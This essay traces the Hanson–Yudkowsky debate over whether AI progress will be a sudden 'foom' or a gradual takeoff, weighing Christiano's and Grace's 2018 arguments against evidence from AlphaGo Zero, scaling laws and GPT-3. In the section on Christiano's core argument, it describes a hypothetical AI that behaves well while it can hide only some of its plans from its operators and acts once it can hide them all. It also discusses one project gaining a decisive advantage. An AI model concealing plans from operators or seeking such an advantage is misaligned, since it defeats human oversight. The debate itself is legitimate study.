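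Hanson asked his interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 assigned to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction. They would have had nothing to work on, and he argued that building a field of experts then would have been silly because a field is only useful shortly before it is needed. Most things that go wrong do so often and on a small scale, like car crashes, and people learn from them. Engineers do look for failures in a nuclear plant in advance, but they have a detailed design to examine. He thought a hundred people were probably enough to think about AI's dangers in the abstract, and ten might be. He also worried about crying wolf, as he thought enthusiasts for space colonies had done for fifty years.

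In 2008 Hanson guessed that emulations were two to six decades off, and he accepted the opinion of most older AI researchers that success with hand-coded AI was many decades away. By 2012 he estimated that human-level AI would take at least a century, and he still thought so in 2019. He distrusted researchers who named a date for AI in general, and preferred to ask them how far their own specialty had come toward human-level ability in the past twenty years. If the answer were a tenth of the way, for example, the rest would take 180 years at the same pace.

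Gradual progress was part of Hanson's case for long timelines. Suppose the expected wait for AI is 200 years. If AI arrives in one unpredictable step, the chance is about half a percent every year, including next year, which might be enough to justify working on it now. If it arrives through many small steps and researchers are, say, halfway there, it is very unlikely to arrive in the next five years. People can therefore wait more safely if progress is less lumpy.

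To people already working on AI safety, agreeing with Hanson seemed to mean agreeing that the work was premature. Anyone who was sure on other grounds that it was urgent therefore had a reason to suspect his argument. This is an inference, since nobody on record gives it as their reason for rejecting Hanson. Christiano avoided the problem by arguing that even a slow takeoff would last only a few years, and that people could easily fail if they hadn't prepared.

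### No observation could settle it

Evidence should move a reader only so far as one view made it more likely than the other did:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if foom is right ÷ probability of the evidence if foom is wrong)

Most of the evidence people could see in 2008 was equally likely under both views, so it gave them no reason to change their minds. Someone who gave foom a 25 percent chance before seeing it should still have given it 25 percent afterward. Evidence twice as likely if foom was wrong would have moved them from odds of 1 to 3 to odds of 1 to 6, or about 14 percent.

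For example, Yudkowsky's and Hanson's views both predicted that AI projects in 2008 would share very little. Yudkowsky observed that projects wrote their own code from scratch and used hardly any knowledge that others had developed. At Jane Street he compared them to species, whose members share genes only with each other, and he took the lack of sharing as a sign that one project's gains would stay inside it. Hanson agreed about the facts, but he replied that new technologies nearly always begin in a confusing variety of designs and later settle on one or two, after which sharing becomes easy. They disagreed about what would happen once the field matured, which nobody could observe yet.

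Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what Hanson's favourite historical case showed. Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, set out in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand amazed professionals. Hanson thought this was as close as anyone had come to his imaginary UberTool, yet it took over nothing. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson counted this failure as evidence against foom. Yudkowsky answered that what matters is how quickly a competitor's output improves its own ability, and that Engelbart's tools did too little to improve his team's ability for anyone to have expected foom.

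Yudkowsky also avoided making predictions that could have embarrassed him. When Hanson suggested checking Yudkowsky's theory against past growth rates, Yudkowsky was surprised, because he had never considered that the theory should produce numbers. He would say that progress should speed up once machines did the research, but not by how much. Hanson drew his numbers from past jumps in the growth rate, but when Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the pattern broke, Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half.

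*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of what each man predicted, describes the search for clear predictions in 700 pages as "painful". Its readers then disagreed with many of the verdicts. One reviewer remarked that a prediction may have been no better than astrology if people still argue about whether it came true after its time has passed. Since people still disagreed after fifteen years of further evidence, readers in 2010 had very little basis for judging who was right.

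They may therefore have been right not to change their minds. But the same defence applies to people who started out thinking foom unlikely, and a lack of evidence doesn't justify confidence in either view. Hanson did have some relevant evidence, since most innovation consists of many small improvements, and small teams rarely take over anything by improving their own tools. A careful reader in 2010 might have given foom a probability anywhere from a few percent to perhaps a third. Only people well above that range were making a clear mistake, and the surviving testimony doesn't show how many there were.

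This explanation doesn't easily account for why people were persuaded in 2018. If they needed new observations, some must have arrived by then, and deep learning is the obvious candidate. But if Christiano's essay persuaded them by argument alone, a lack of observations doesn't explain why they weren't persuaded earlier.

### The rest of Hanson's package

Christiano regarded Hanson as a central example of someone who expects a slow takeoff. But he wrote in 2018 that many of Hanson's more detailed claims, such as that AI will be messy and have lots of parts, were irrelevant to that conclusion. Christiano disagreed with many of these claims and thought they distracted from the strongest part of the argument.

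Christiano is judging the argument here, and doesn't say that the details had put anybody off. Alexander comes a little closer to saying so. He recalls that Hanson's ideas seemed "a bit weird" even in 2008, which he attributes to Hanson's belief that the first AIs would be uploaded human brains.

The debate spent a lot of time on side issues. Both of Shulman's guest posts are about emulations. Hanson wrote another post praising Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat and his colleagues had been typing common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Yudkowsky replied that Cyc understood nothing apart from counting and some simple logic. When the 2023 review appeared, one commenter still remembered Hanson as someone whose model implied that deep learning couldn't possibly work, and quoted the Cyc post as evidence. Readers who only wanted to know whether one project could outgrow the world had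 to form a view about Cyc, or at least read through an argument about it.

Hanson's argument about locality, however, depended on the mind being messy. He doubted that one team could get far ahead because he thought there were many small insights to find rather than a few large ones. He told AI Impacts that people who expect a few large insights tend to think of von Neumann and assume he had about five things the rest of us lack. Christiano was right that the messy mind is irrelevant to whether weaker AI will come before stronger AI, but Hanson was using it to defend a different conclusion, about whether one team could get far ahead.

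Yudkowsky's case also had many parts, but he described them as separate reasons why growth might shoot upwards, not all of which had to be true. Readers who doubted one could still accept the rest, whereas doubt about one part of Hanson's package could easily lead them to reject all of it. An opponent who rebutted one of Yudkowsky's reasons still had to answer the others. Christiano ran into this problem in 2018, when he complained that people seemed to have "wildly different reasons" for expecting a fast takeoff.

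If the gradualist case failed to persuade mainly because it was bundled with emulations and Cyc, a version without them should have done better. Grace published one in 2009, and it had no visible effect. This isn't a fair test, because it appeared on her personal blog and probably had few readers, but it is the only test available, and it counts against the bundling explanation.

### Past cases against mechanisms

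Yudkowsky thought the right forecasting method depended on the problem. Engineers can calculate the path of the first moon rocket because they understand every part of it. For familiar projects that people are always too optimistic about, it is better to ask how similar projects turned out. But he argued that when something is truly new, comparing it with past cases only produces quarrels about what counts as similar, and forecasters should look at the causes and draw rough conclusions. The computer industry had doubled the power of its chips on a steady schedule, but human engineers had set that schedule. If minds running a million times faster took over the work, he would be "downright indignant" to see progress slow down.

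Hanson argued that one could reason about AI without either a loose analogy or a model of causes, by using abstractions that keep only the features relevant to the question. To know that it is a bad idea to hold up a hammer in a lightning storm, for example, one needs to know only that the hammer is long and conducts electricity. In Yudkowsky's scenario, AI was a system whose capacity depended on its knowledge and which suddenly began to grow faster, and Hanson thought the economics of growth already had concepts for such systems.

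Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky accepted the other's evidence. Yudkowsky found the comparison between Engelbart's mouse and a self-improving AI "flabbergasting". He objected that using one word, "singularity", for human brains, farming, industry and AI assumes most of the conclusion. Hanson objected, then and again in 2013, that Yudkowsky's concepts were untested.

They came closest to a real test when Yudkowsky asked whether chips would still have improved at the same pace if the computers of 1970 had been able to run a human-level researcher. Hanson pointed to his own economic model with computer-based workers. Yudkowsky read it and found that the machine workers became cheaper over time but never thought faster. Hanson explained that the simplest models use one quantity for all labour, covering both the number of workers and how fast each one thinks. Yudkowsky answered that nine women can't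 have a baby in one month. He also asked how many new assumptions Hanson could add to a standard model before it, too, became an untested theory. This was a fair question, because machine minds are well outside the conditions in which standard economics was tested.

Yudkowsky complained about this kind of stalemate in 2012, calling it "reference class tennis." Alexander describes the phrase as an old idiom in the community around LessWrong. A reference class is the group of past cases to which a new case is compared. One side might say that AI is like the computer, which needed decades of small improvements before it changed the world. The other might reply that AI is like the atomic bomb, which went from impossible to capable of destroying a city in one step. Both comparisons are accurate within limits, but neither shows which invention AI will resemble, so the argument can continue indefinitely.

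This explains very well why Hanson and Yudkowsky never converged, but much less well why their readers took so long to be persuaded. In 2018 Christiano and Grace also relied heavily on the record of past technologies, and many people who had heard that kind of evidence from Hanson for years now found it persuasive.

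## How much did deep learning change minds?

Deep learning does not seem to explain why opinion shifted in 2018. It became the main method of AI research in the decade between the debate and the essays by Christiano and Grace, and it supplied observations that readers in 2010 had lacked. But there is little sign that the results before 2018 favoured gradual progress, or that people who changed their minds cited them.

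A deep learning system learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules, so it can learn to recognise cats without a programmer describing what they look like. It is a neural network, made of layers of simple units that each add up their inputs and pass on the result. Adjustable numbers called parameters set how much each input counts. During training, a computer gives the network an example, measures how wrong its answer is (the loss), and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. It repeats this millions of times.

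### From photographs to Go

Deep learning took off in 2012, when a network called AlexNet won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. According to OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, training it took five to six days on two video-game graphics cards.

AlexNet was awkward for both debaters. Hanson had admired Cyc's hand-entered database of common sense, and AlexNet did better without any such knowledge. But Yudkowsky had guessed in 2008 that a desktop computer from that year, or perhaps even from 1996, could run a mind about as clever as a person's. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* argues that the most important thing about AlexNet was its use of graphics chips, which made a much bigger network practical, rather than any particular algorithm. In 2011 Hanson had written that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously", which describes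 AlexNet rather well.

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) reports that most Go researchers outside DeepMind had not expected a champion-level program soon. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast put the chance of a program beating a top player that year at around 30 percent, until DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had already beaten the European champion, Fan Hui.

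AlphaGo used old techniques, though it looked like a jump to outsiders. Researchers had published work in 1997 on training Go programs through play against themselves, and in 1999 on using a neural network to narrow down the moves worth considering. DeepMind put far more computing power and design effort behind these ideas than anyone had before. AlphaGo therefore fits both a story of sudden progress by one laboratory and a story of a rich company combining other people's ideas.

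Yudkowsky took AlphaGo's wins as support for his side of the debate. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016), which he wrote after the second game, he was struck that human players thought the games were close, yet AlphaGo won. He later added that the way AlphaGo lost the fourth game had at least partly invalidated the post.

Hanson answered by comparing firms and nations. A small, secretive team can greatly improve one product, so a single firm's progress is often lumpy. A nation's progress is much steadier because it combines the work of many teams, and a nation that stopped sharing with others would hurt itself badly. A Go program has the scope of a product, but AGI would need a range of abilities more like a nation's. He invited his opponents to collect data on software projects and show him a class of AI programs whose improvements were unusually large and general.

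### The AlphaGo Zero exchange

In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without seeing any human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the method. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure then looks ahead from that position and usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. Training adjusts the network to match the search's choices and the game's actual winner. The better network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

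AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. A second, larger network trained for 40 days and beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master used much the same method but also drew on human games, and it had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to imitate human players. This network was better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program could beat it within a day of training.

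Yudkowsky and Hanson resumed their old argument in response to this result. *AI Takeoff*, LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, dates Yudkowsky's post on the site to 21 October and Hanson's reply to the next day.

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) first noted that DeepMind's program had improved when DeepMind discarded centuries of Go openings, tactics and teaching. As Yudkowsky understood Hanson, the store of skills that people have built up is what prevents an AI from gaining abilities quickly. AlphaGo Zero was also much simpler than Hanson's view implied. Hanson expected no laboratory to get far ahead, because adapting AI to any field should take many components from many companies. Yudkowsky thought that if others couldn't build an AlphaGo Zero, Google had chips they couldn't buy, DeepMind had expertise they lacked, or both.

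He also pointed out that in about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being so strong that DeepMind had more or less stopped bothering with them. In 2008 he had explained such rapid gains mostly by self-improvement, but here a simpler and better design had been enough.

Yudkowsky expected the objection that Go is a closed world, where a program can make all the experience it needs by playing itself. He replied that people play Go in the same closed world and still needed centuries to learn it. If Hanson now wanted to say that the real world contains facts that even a very fast learner can't pick up quickly, Yudkowsky argued, he should write that assumption down so everybody could see whether it held. Yudkowsky agreed that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI. He also admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had "lost money betting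 against the speed of its capability gains".

Hanson replied that he had never denied that an economy run by AI could grow faster than today's. For him, the question was whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the whole economy. AI had often improved quickly at narrow tasks, he said, but its average progress across everything people do had been slow.

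He added that computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs. Software sorts lists and fits straight lines to data far better than anyone can. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more such tool and doubted that it was the last one needed, or close to it. To solve most real problems, programmers combine simple tools in ways so complicated that managing the complexity becomes the main difficulty. A single tool's design can matter a great deal, but in a broad system it matters less than the system's many details. He granted that neither view would be easy to disprove.

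In the comments, Hanson argued that going from N simple general tools to N + 1 is not much evidence about how many are needed. A reader objected that earlier game-playing programs had been the sort of complicated combinations Hanson described, and that DeepMind had removed the complications and got a better player. That is a good objection. AlphaGo Zero made it more believable that general methods can replace hand-built detail elsewhere too, so it should have moved people somewhat towards Yudkowsky on that point. It was much weaker evidence about whether one team could do this for every task at once.

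Another reader leaned toward Hanson's model but named two discoveries that would change their mind: a scientific consensus that the human brain is simple and uniform, and a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complicated. The reader thought AlphaGo Zero might belong to such a record, but it was only a single case.

Commenters under Yudkowsky's post wondered whether the method would work for chess. One doubted it, because chess rewards fast calculation more than subtle judgement, and suspected that a chess program might do best with no neural network at all. In December DeepMind reported that a version called AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish, one of the best chess programs, after a day of training. The doubter then estimated that AlphaZero had about 5,000 times as much processing power as Stockfish, and suggested that Stockfish might have done as well with the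 same amount.

### Who could copy AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky opened his post by noting that AlphaGo Zero used four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. It used those four to play, but training took far more. The program spent about 0.4 seconds on each move, and a game of Go lasts about two hundred moves, so its 4.9 million training games would have taken roughly twelve years if played one after another. To finish in three days, DeepMind must have run well over a thousand games at once.

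People at the time could easily miss this. Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help* reports that David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, told a news agency it showed that "algorithms matter much more" than big data and massive computation. Seven months later, OpenAI estimated how much computing researchers had used to train the best-known systems since 2012. AlphaGo Zero had used the most, about 300,000 times as much as AlexNet.

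DeepMind's measurements gave some support to Silver's point about algorithms, though. Strength in Go is measured in Elo points, and a player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four. Silver and colleagues found that using a newer type of network, the residual network, added over 600 points, and that merging two networks into one added about another 600. Such large gains from two design changes favour Yudkowsky, who always said design mattered most. But researchers at Microsoft had invented and published the residual network for recognising images, so a good part of DeepMind's gain came from the kind of borrowing between companies that Hanson expected.

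Others soon borrowed from DeepMind in turn. Facebook's version, ELF OpenGo, trained for two weeks on 2,000 graphics processors and beat professionals, according to *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020). Volunteers who donated computer time built another, Leela Zero, and a third program, KataGo, reached superhuman strength much faster than either. *Learning to Play* (2026) also mentions a program by the Chinese company Tencent. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* estimates that DeepMind itself needed about one-eighth as much computing to reach the same level a year later.

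DeepMind's lead was therefore real but temporary, and it shrank partly because the company published its method. A company that thought it was about to take over the world might not publish, so AlphaGo Zero is weak evidence about what would happen in that case.

### Predictable scaling

On 1 December 2017, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu published *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. The result drew less attention than DeepMind's work but fits gradual progress better than any of it. The researchers used roughly fifty years of processor time to train networks on larger and larger portions of the same data, in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. In all four fields the error fell along a power law, a smooth curve on which each doubling of the data removes the same fraction of the error.

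They also found that a better network design lowered the whole curve but did not make it steeper. If that holds generally, a clever idea gives a one-off gain, after which its inventors face the same diminishing returns as everybody else. Foom instead requires a series of ideas in which each makes the next easier to find.

The best-known version of this work came from OpenAI in January 2020. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, studied networks that predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. When the network was the right size for the available computing and had plenty of data, its loss followed

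L(C) = (C₀ ÷ C)^0.050

where L is the loss, C is the computing used in training, and C₀ is a constant. Ten times as much computing multiplies the loss by 0.89, so it cuts the loss by about 11 percent. To halve the loss takes about a million times as much. The pattern held over roughly eight factors of ten, and the network's shape made little difference.

If progress comes this way, a small project can't easily leap ahead, because even a modest gain takes an enormous amount of computing, and anyone with a similar budget can get the same gain. OpenAI estimated that the computing used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, after doubling about every two years for half a century. AlexNet was trained on two graphics cards in 2012, but by OpenAI's estimate, the hardware for the largest runs cost millions of dollars to buy by 2018.

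But by the same formula, a new idea that cuts the loss by 11 percent helps as much as ten times the computing. The transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, matched an older translation system with 61 times less computing, according to OpenAI. A project that found several ideas like that and kept them secret could beat much richer rivals. But Google published the transformer and nearly everybody adopted it, so one company's improvement helped with speech, images and text across the industry. This bore out Hanson's side of the 2008 argument about sharing.

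### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020), both transformers trained to predict text, showed how abilities change as the loss falls. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and could answer questions without special training, but it got only 4 percent right on one test of general knowledge. Over the following year other companies built similar models with 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters, and GPT-3 had 175 billion.

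Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave GPT-3 a few examples of a task in plain text and then a new case to solve, without further training. On one set of trivia questions, it did better than systems trained specially for the task. This was close to the second thing Hanson's undecided reader had asked for, since GPT-3 was far more capable than GPT-2 and hardly more complicated. It was also evidence against the idea that a broad system needs many special-purpose parts.

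The team trained eight models of different sizes to see how each ability grew with size. Many grew smoothly. People trying to tell the models' news articles from real ones were right 76 percent of the time for the smallest model and 52 percent for the largest, barely better than guessing, with most of the others in between. Unscrambling words also improved fairly steadily, but arithmetic improved abruptly. The second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, added three-digit numbers correctly less than 10 percent of the time, while the largest managed 80 percent. The team searched the training text for 2,000 of the addition problems and found only 17, so few of the answers can have come from memory.

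The scaling law for model size that Kaplan and colleagues fitted predicts that the larger of those two models would have a loss only about 18 percent lower. A smooth fall in loss can hide a jump like this because the loss is an average over all the text the model predicts. Very little of that text is addition, so a model could learn to carry digits correctly with almost no change in its loss.

The scoring also matters, because an answer with one wrong digit counts as wrong. Suppose a model gets each of three digits right 45 percent of the time, independently. It will get the whole sum right about 9 percent of the time (0.45 × 0.45 × 0.45). At 93 percent per digit, it will get about 80 percent of the sums right, so roughly doubling the accuracy per digit raises the score about ninefold. And since the largest model was thirteen times the size of the next one, nobody could tell from these results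 whether the ability appeared suddenly or gradually across intermediate sizes that OpenAI hadn't trained.

So gradualists could point to the gradual fall in loss and the steady improvement across the series of models, while Yudkowsky's side could point to the sudden improvement in arithmetic. Abilities matter more than loss for judging danger. But a jump at one task in one model is much narrower than a jump at every task, and it didn't let OpenAI outgrow anyone else.

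### The timing

Christiano and Grace published their essays in the last week of February 2018. Only some of these results could have prepared readers for them.

| Result | Date | Distance from the 2018 essays |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | More than five years before |
| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | March 2016 | Almost two years before |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | Four months before |
| Baidu's scaling curves | December 2017 | Under three months before |
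| OpenAI's estimate of computing growth | May 2018 | Three months after |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | One year after |
| OpenAI's scaling laws | January 2020 | Almost two years after |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | More than two years after |

GPT-2, GPT-3 and the scaling laws therefore can't have started the shift. Baidu's paper came early enough, but the readers who explained in 2018 what had changed their minds talked about chimpanzees and the meaning of "slow", not error curves. AlphaGo Zero, the result that people interested in takeoff had discussed most, appeared four months before many of them moved towards the view that progress would be gradual, but most of those who said it had affected them took it as evidence against that view.

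Yudkowsky is the clearest case. AlphaGo improved faster than he had bet it would, so he concluded that reality was even further from Hanson's position than his own views were, and he believed this more strongly after GPT-3. In October 2017, one reader arguing with Hanson counted AlphaGo Zero as perhaps the third or fourth sign of the same pattern, after image recognition and Atari games, and was beginning to believe in it. The moderator who featured Yudkowsky's post praised it for bringing new evidence to the debate.

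A few people moved the other way. Peter McCluskey wrote in a comment on Yudkowsky's post that he had become much more confident over the previous two years that Hanson was right about chimps and humans. The reason was Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success*, not deep learning. The book reports that three-year-old children do slightly worse than three-year-old chimps on most parts of IQ-like tests, and better only at learning from others. McCluskey asked why, if humans have a big advantage in general intelligence, it is so hard to see at that age.

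Only one comment from that month clearly cites the state of machine learning as a reason to expect a smaller foom. Its writer thought researchers would need systems already good at learning how to learn before they could build AGI, so full self-improvement would add little when it came. Christiano made a similar argument four months later.

Hanson hardly changed his mind. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that AlphaGo was "a lump", larger than one would expect if every team made equal progress all the time, but no larger than the lumps in the previous seventy years of computing. He said that impressive demonstrations had also set off earlier waves of excitement about AI, and he wanted to know what made this one different.

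This testimony comes from a few people who often argued online, and deep learning could have influenced others in ways they didn't notice or mention. By 2018, for instance, someone arguing for gradual progress could point to large companies training neural networks instead of discussing Cyc and brain emulations. That probably made the argument easier to take seriously, though nobody seems to have said so at the time.

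Deep learning probably did more to keep people persuaded after 2018. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, wrote under Yudkowsky's post in about 2020 that much of it also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, because a simple, off-the-shelf design with a lot of computing power was beating specialised programs. Kokotajlo was less sure that one project was pulling far ahead, and a year later put GPT-3's lead at a year or two and judged that others had by then clearly overtaken it. People who had accepted Christiano's argument in 2018 could see that a weaker model came before each stronger one and that competitors caught up. Yudkowsky could see from the same models how little design it took to make them general.

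## What did Christiano and Grace add in 2018?

Christiano and Grace both published on 24 February 2018. Grace wrote in her announcement that Christiano "had basically the same idea at the same time", which was to check whether people's reasons for expecting a sudden jump were sound. Christiano's essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, argues that a slow takeoff is more likely than a fast one. Grace's piece for AI Impacts, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, is closer to a reference page. It lists eleven arguments for a jump, answers each one, and in most cases says what evidence would make the argument convincing. It concludes only that none of them is convincing so far.

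### The core argument

Christiano thought that he and his opponents disagreed mostly about what happens before anyone builds powerful AGI. They pictured a world much like 2018, except that somebody was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. He pictured a world that weaker AI had already turned upside down. His reasoning had three steps:

1. A worse version of something is easier to build, so people will probably build a slightly worse AI before they build an incredibly intelligent one.
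2. The slightly worse AI would change the world almost as much. The economy would grow almost as fast, and its owners would have almost as much military power.
3. When the incredibly intelligent AI arrives, it therefore arrives in a world that is already changing very quickly.

Hardly anyone disputes the first step. For the second, Christiano relied on investors' greed. Suppose a company can raise $10 billion to train an AI that could take over the world. He argued that six months earlier, someone would almost certainly have found it worthwhile to raise $5 billion for an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and to collect six months of absurd profits. He thought history supported this kind of argument very well, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

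Yudkowsky disputed the second step when he went through the essay in 2021, in an exchange that he and Christiano later published. He argued that a system can contain nearly all the ideas of its successor and have hardly any of its effect. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95 percent of its ideas and 10 percent of its transactions. Physicists at the University of Chicago had a nuclear reactor that could almost sustain a chain reaction only an hour before they had one that could. AlphaGo added little to earlier AI technology but still broke the trend in playing strength.

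These examples show that the second step doesn't always hold. They are a weaker guide to AI, because Christiano's argument depends on rich competitors pursuing an obvious prize, and few investors were looking for Bitcoin before it existed. But Yudkowsky had another objection that holds even when competition is fierce. An AI that can hide only 95 percent of its plans from its operators has a reason to behave well until it can hide all of them, and then it has a reason to act. No investor would pay for the intermediate stage, and the operators might mistake it for good behaviour.

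### The answer about chimpanzees

Several readers credited Christiano's answer to the chimp argument with changing their minds. His answer rests on a general claim about optimization. A process that optimizes one quantity improves it gradually, but other quantities may change abruptly along the way. For example, a carmaker that cares only about speed will probably make each model a little faster than the last, but the noise inside the car may change completely when the company switches engines.

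Christiano argued that our ancestors' ability to do science and build technology was a side effect of traits that helped individuals survive and have children. Evolution also favors only traits that help right away, so it would not have made chimps better at science even if that would have helped them in the long run. AI developers, by contrast, will be trying to make their systems useful, so Christiano expected a chimp-level AI to look nothing like a chimp. He thought such an AI would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive strategic advantage if it had appeared in 2018.

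He also argued that the human case could move a reasonable person only so far. Let *p* be the probability, before looking at human evolution, that his explanation is right. Then even if intelligence is an ordinary technology, there is a chance of at least about *p* of seeing a leap like the one from chimps to humans. So the leap can favour the other view by a limited amount:

largest possible change in the odds = 1 ÷ *p*

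Suppose someone starts with odds of 1 to 9 on AI making a sudden jump and gives Christiano's explanation a one-in-three chance. The human case can then at most triple those odds to 3 to 9, or 25 percent. With a one-in-twenty chance, the odds can rise to 20 to 9, or 69 percent. The limit is weaker when the explanation is less plausible, and Yudkowsky thought we often shouldn't give a high probability to theories that explain away the few awkward facts we have.

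Yudkowsky's main objection was that evolution hadn't selected humans for building nuclear plants either. It had selected them for things like chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and the same brains could also build nuclear plants. Adding fairly few genes to something like a chimp had opened up a huge number of fields at once. He took this as evidence that such designs exist and that AI researchers could run into one. He accepted that aiming for general ability from the start should change the curve's shape somewhat, but he saw no reason the new curve had to be smooth.

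Christiano removed a reason to expect a jump in usefulness, and Yudkowsky showed that a jump remains possible. We can't tell from either point how likely researchers are to find a design that would cause such a jump before ordinary progress has made AI enormously important. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* later criticised Christiano's answer, but the critique made its author only slightly more inclined to expect a very fast takeoff.

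AI Impacts gave much the same answer as Christiano. It also suggested, much as Hanson might have, that humans may owe their success less to individual intelligence than to language and other ways of sharing discoveries. If so, a more intelligent machine would not necessarily repeat the leap.

### Missing ingredients

Some people expected a jump because they thought AGI lacked one crucial ingredient, which Christiano called the "secret sauce". He replied that such ingredients seemed uncommon in the history of technology and that AI applications had depended little on key insights. He asked for his opponents' best examples. Yudkowsky's list in 2021 included fission weapons, the Wright brothers' aeroplane, AlphaGo, transformers, and AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins and had shocked specialists.

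AI Impacts considered the related idea that intelligence is one simple algorithm. It answered that people have invented many simple things, and large jumps are still rare. The argument would be compelling if there were both a strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple even among inventions and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

Some people still believe in a missing ingredient. *Foom & Doom 1* estimates that a future kind of AI could go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence with zero to thirty person-years of research. If so, there would be no profitable weaker version to sell, and Christiano's second step would fail. The essay calls this belief unusual and wildly different from what happened with language models. Some inventions, such as wheeled suitcases, appear suddenly even though people could have made them many years earlier, but this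 is rare where the possible profits are extreme.

### Thresholds

Another argument is that AI will change character when it becomes universal, meaning that it can learn almost anything given enough time. Christiano thought this argument came from picturing weak AI as a human with a handicap that shrinks to nothing. If universality is very valuable, developers will accept slower or more expensive systems to get it early. The first universal AI will then be weak, and will arrive well before AI transforms the world.

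Yudkowsky found it "very plausibly true" that the first universal systems would be weaker than humans. But he asked what would happen when their owners gave them a hundred times more computing power. Christiano's argument depends on the systems still needing several more years to become dangerous after that, but nothing in it shows that they would.

AI Impacts addressed a more general worry, that steady technical progress can produce a sudden jump in value. Its example was a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets travel faster than 500 metres per second. Manufacturers whose guns reach only 100 metres per second would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to pass that threshold. When they succeed, bullet speed jumps, but so does the price, so value for money hardly changes. Nuclear weapons may be a real example, since they greatly increased explosive power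 per kilogram without clearly making explosions cheaper. AI Impacts admitted it didn't know how well the evidence supported this theory. The theory also requires manufacturers to know where the threshold is.

Human ability might be a threshold, if machines that catch up with people soon leave them far behind. In 2021 Grace told Daniel Filan, in *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, that people kept repeating this claim about narrow tasks without checking it. Chess programs played at roughly amateur level almost from the start, but took about fifty years to become superhuman. Go programs improved much faster at the end, so chess alone isn't enough to settle the question.

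### Self-improvement

Christiano answered the argument from recursive self-improvement by saying that AI which is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI which is great at it. Yudkowsky replied, "Oh, come on", and returned to the example of a nuclear reactor, where a tiny improvement in the design can determine whether the reaction fades out or explodes. In a reactor, each neutron causes the release of *k* new ones on average. If *k* is 0.999, ten thousand rounds leave about one neutron for every 22,000 at the start. If *k* is 1.001, they multiply the number of neutrons by about 22,000.

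The comparison also partly favours Christiano. A reactor that can't sustain a reaction alone still multiplies a steady supply of neutrons from outside by 1 ÷ (1 − *k*), which is ten times at 0.9, a hundred times at 0.99 and a thousand times at 0.999. An AI that fell just short of driving its own progress could likewise multiply the work of human researchers many times over, and people would notice. How much warning they got would depend on how long AI took to go from 0.9 to 1, which we can't infer from reactors. Yudkowsky guessed that a month, or even an hour, might separate mediocre self-improvement from great self-improvement, while Christiano expected the transition to take much longer.

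AI Impacts observed that feedback loops are common but they very rarely grow fast enough, for long enough, to dominate the world. It wanted either a strong reason to think this loop was exceptional or a numerical model that predicted very fast growth.

### Slow and fast in numbers

Christiano's test for a slow takeoff compares how long world output takes to double at different times. Doubling in *n* years requires yearly growth of

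2^(1/*n*) − 1

which is about 19 percent for four years and 100 percent for one. He expected the same pattern at lower speeds, with a doubling in eight years (9 percent growth) before the first doubling in two (41 percent). By the figures in UNCTAD's *Development and Globalization* (2016), actual growth from 1990 to 2015 was about 2.6 percent a year.

One reader at first thought any economy would pass the test by definition, because an economy that doubles in one year has also doubled over the four years that include it. But the test requires the four-year period to end before the one-year period begins. The two invented economies below both start at 100 and first double within a single year in year 8.

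| Year | Slow takeoff: growth | Output | Fast takeoff: growth | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 105 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 10% | 116 | 3% | 106 |
| 3 | 15% | 133 | 3% | 109 |
| 4 | 20% | 159 | 3% | 113 |
| 5 | 25% | 199 | 3% | 116 |
| 6 | 35% | 269 | 10% | 128 |
| 7 | 60% | 430 | 30% | 166 |
| 8 | 100% | 861 | 100% | 332 |

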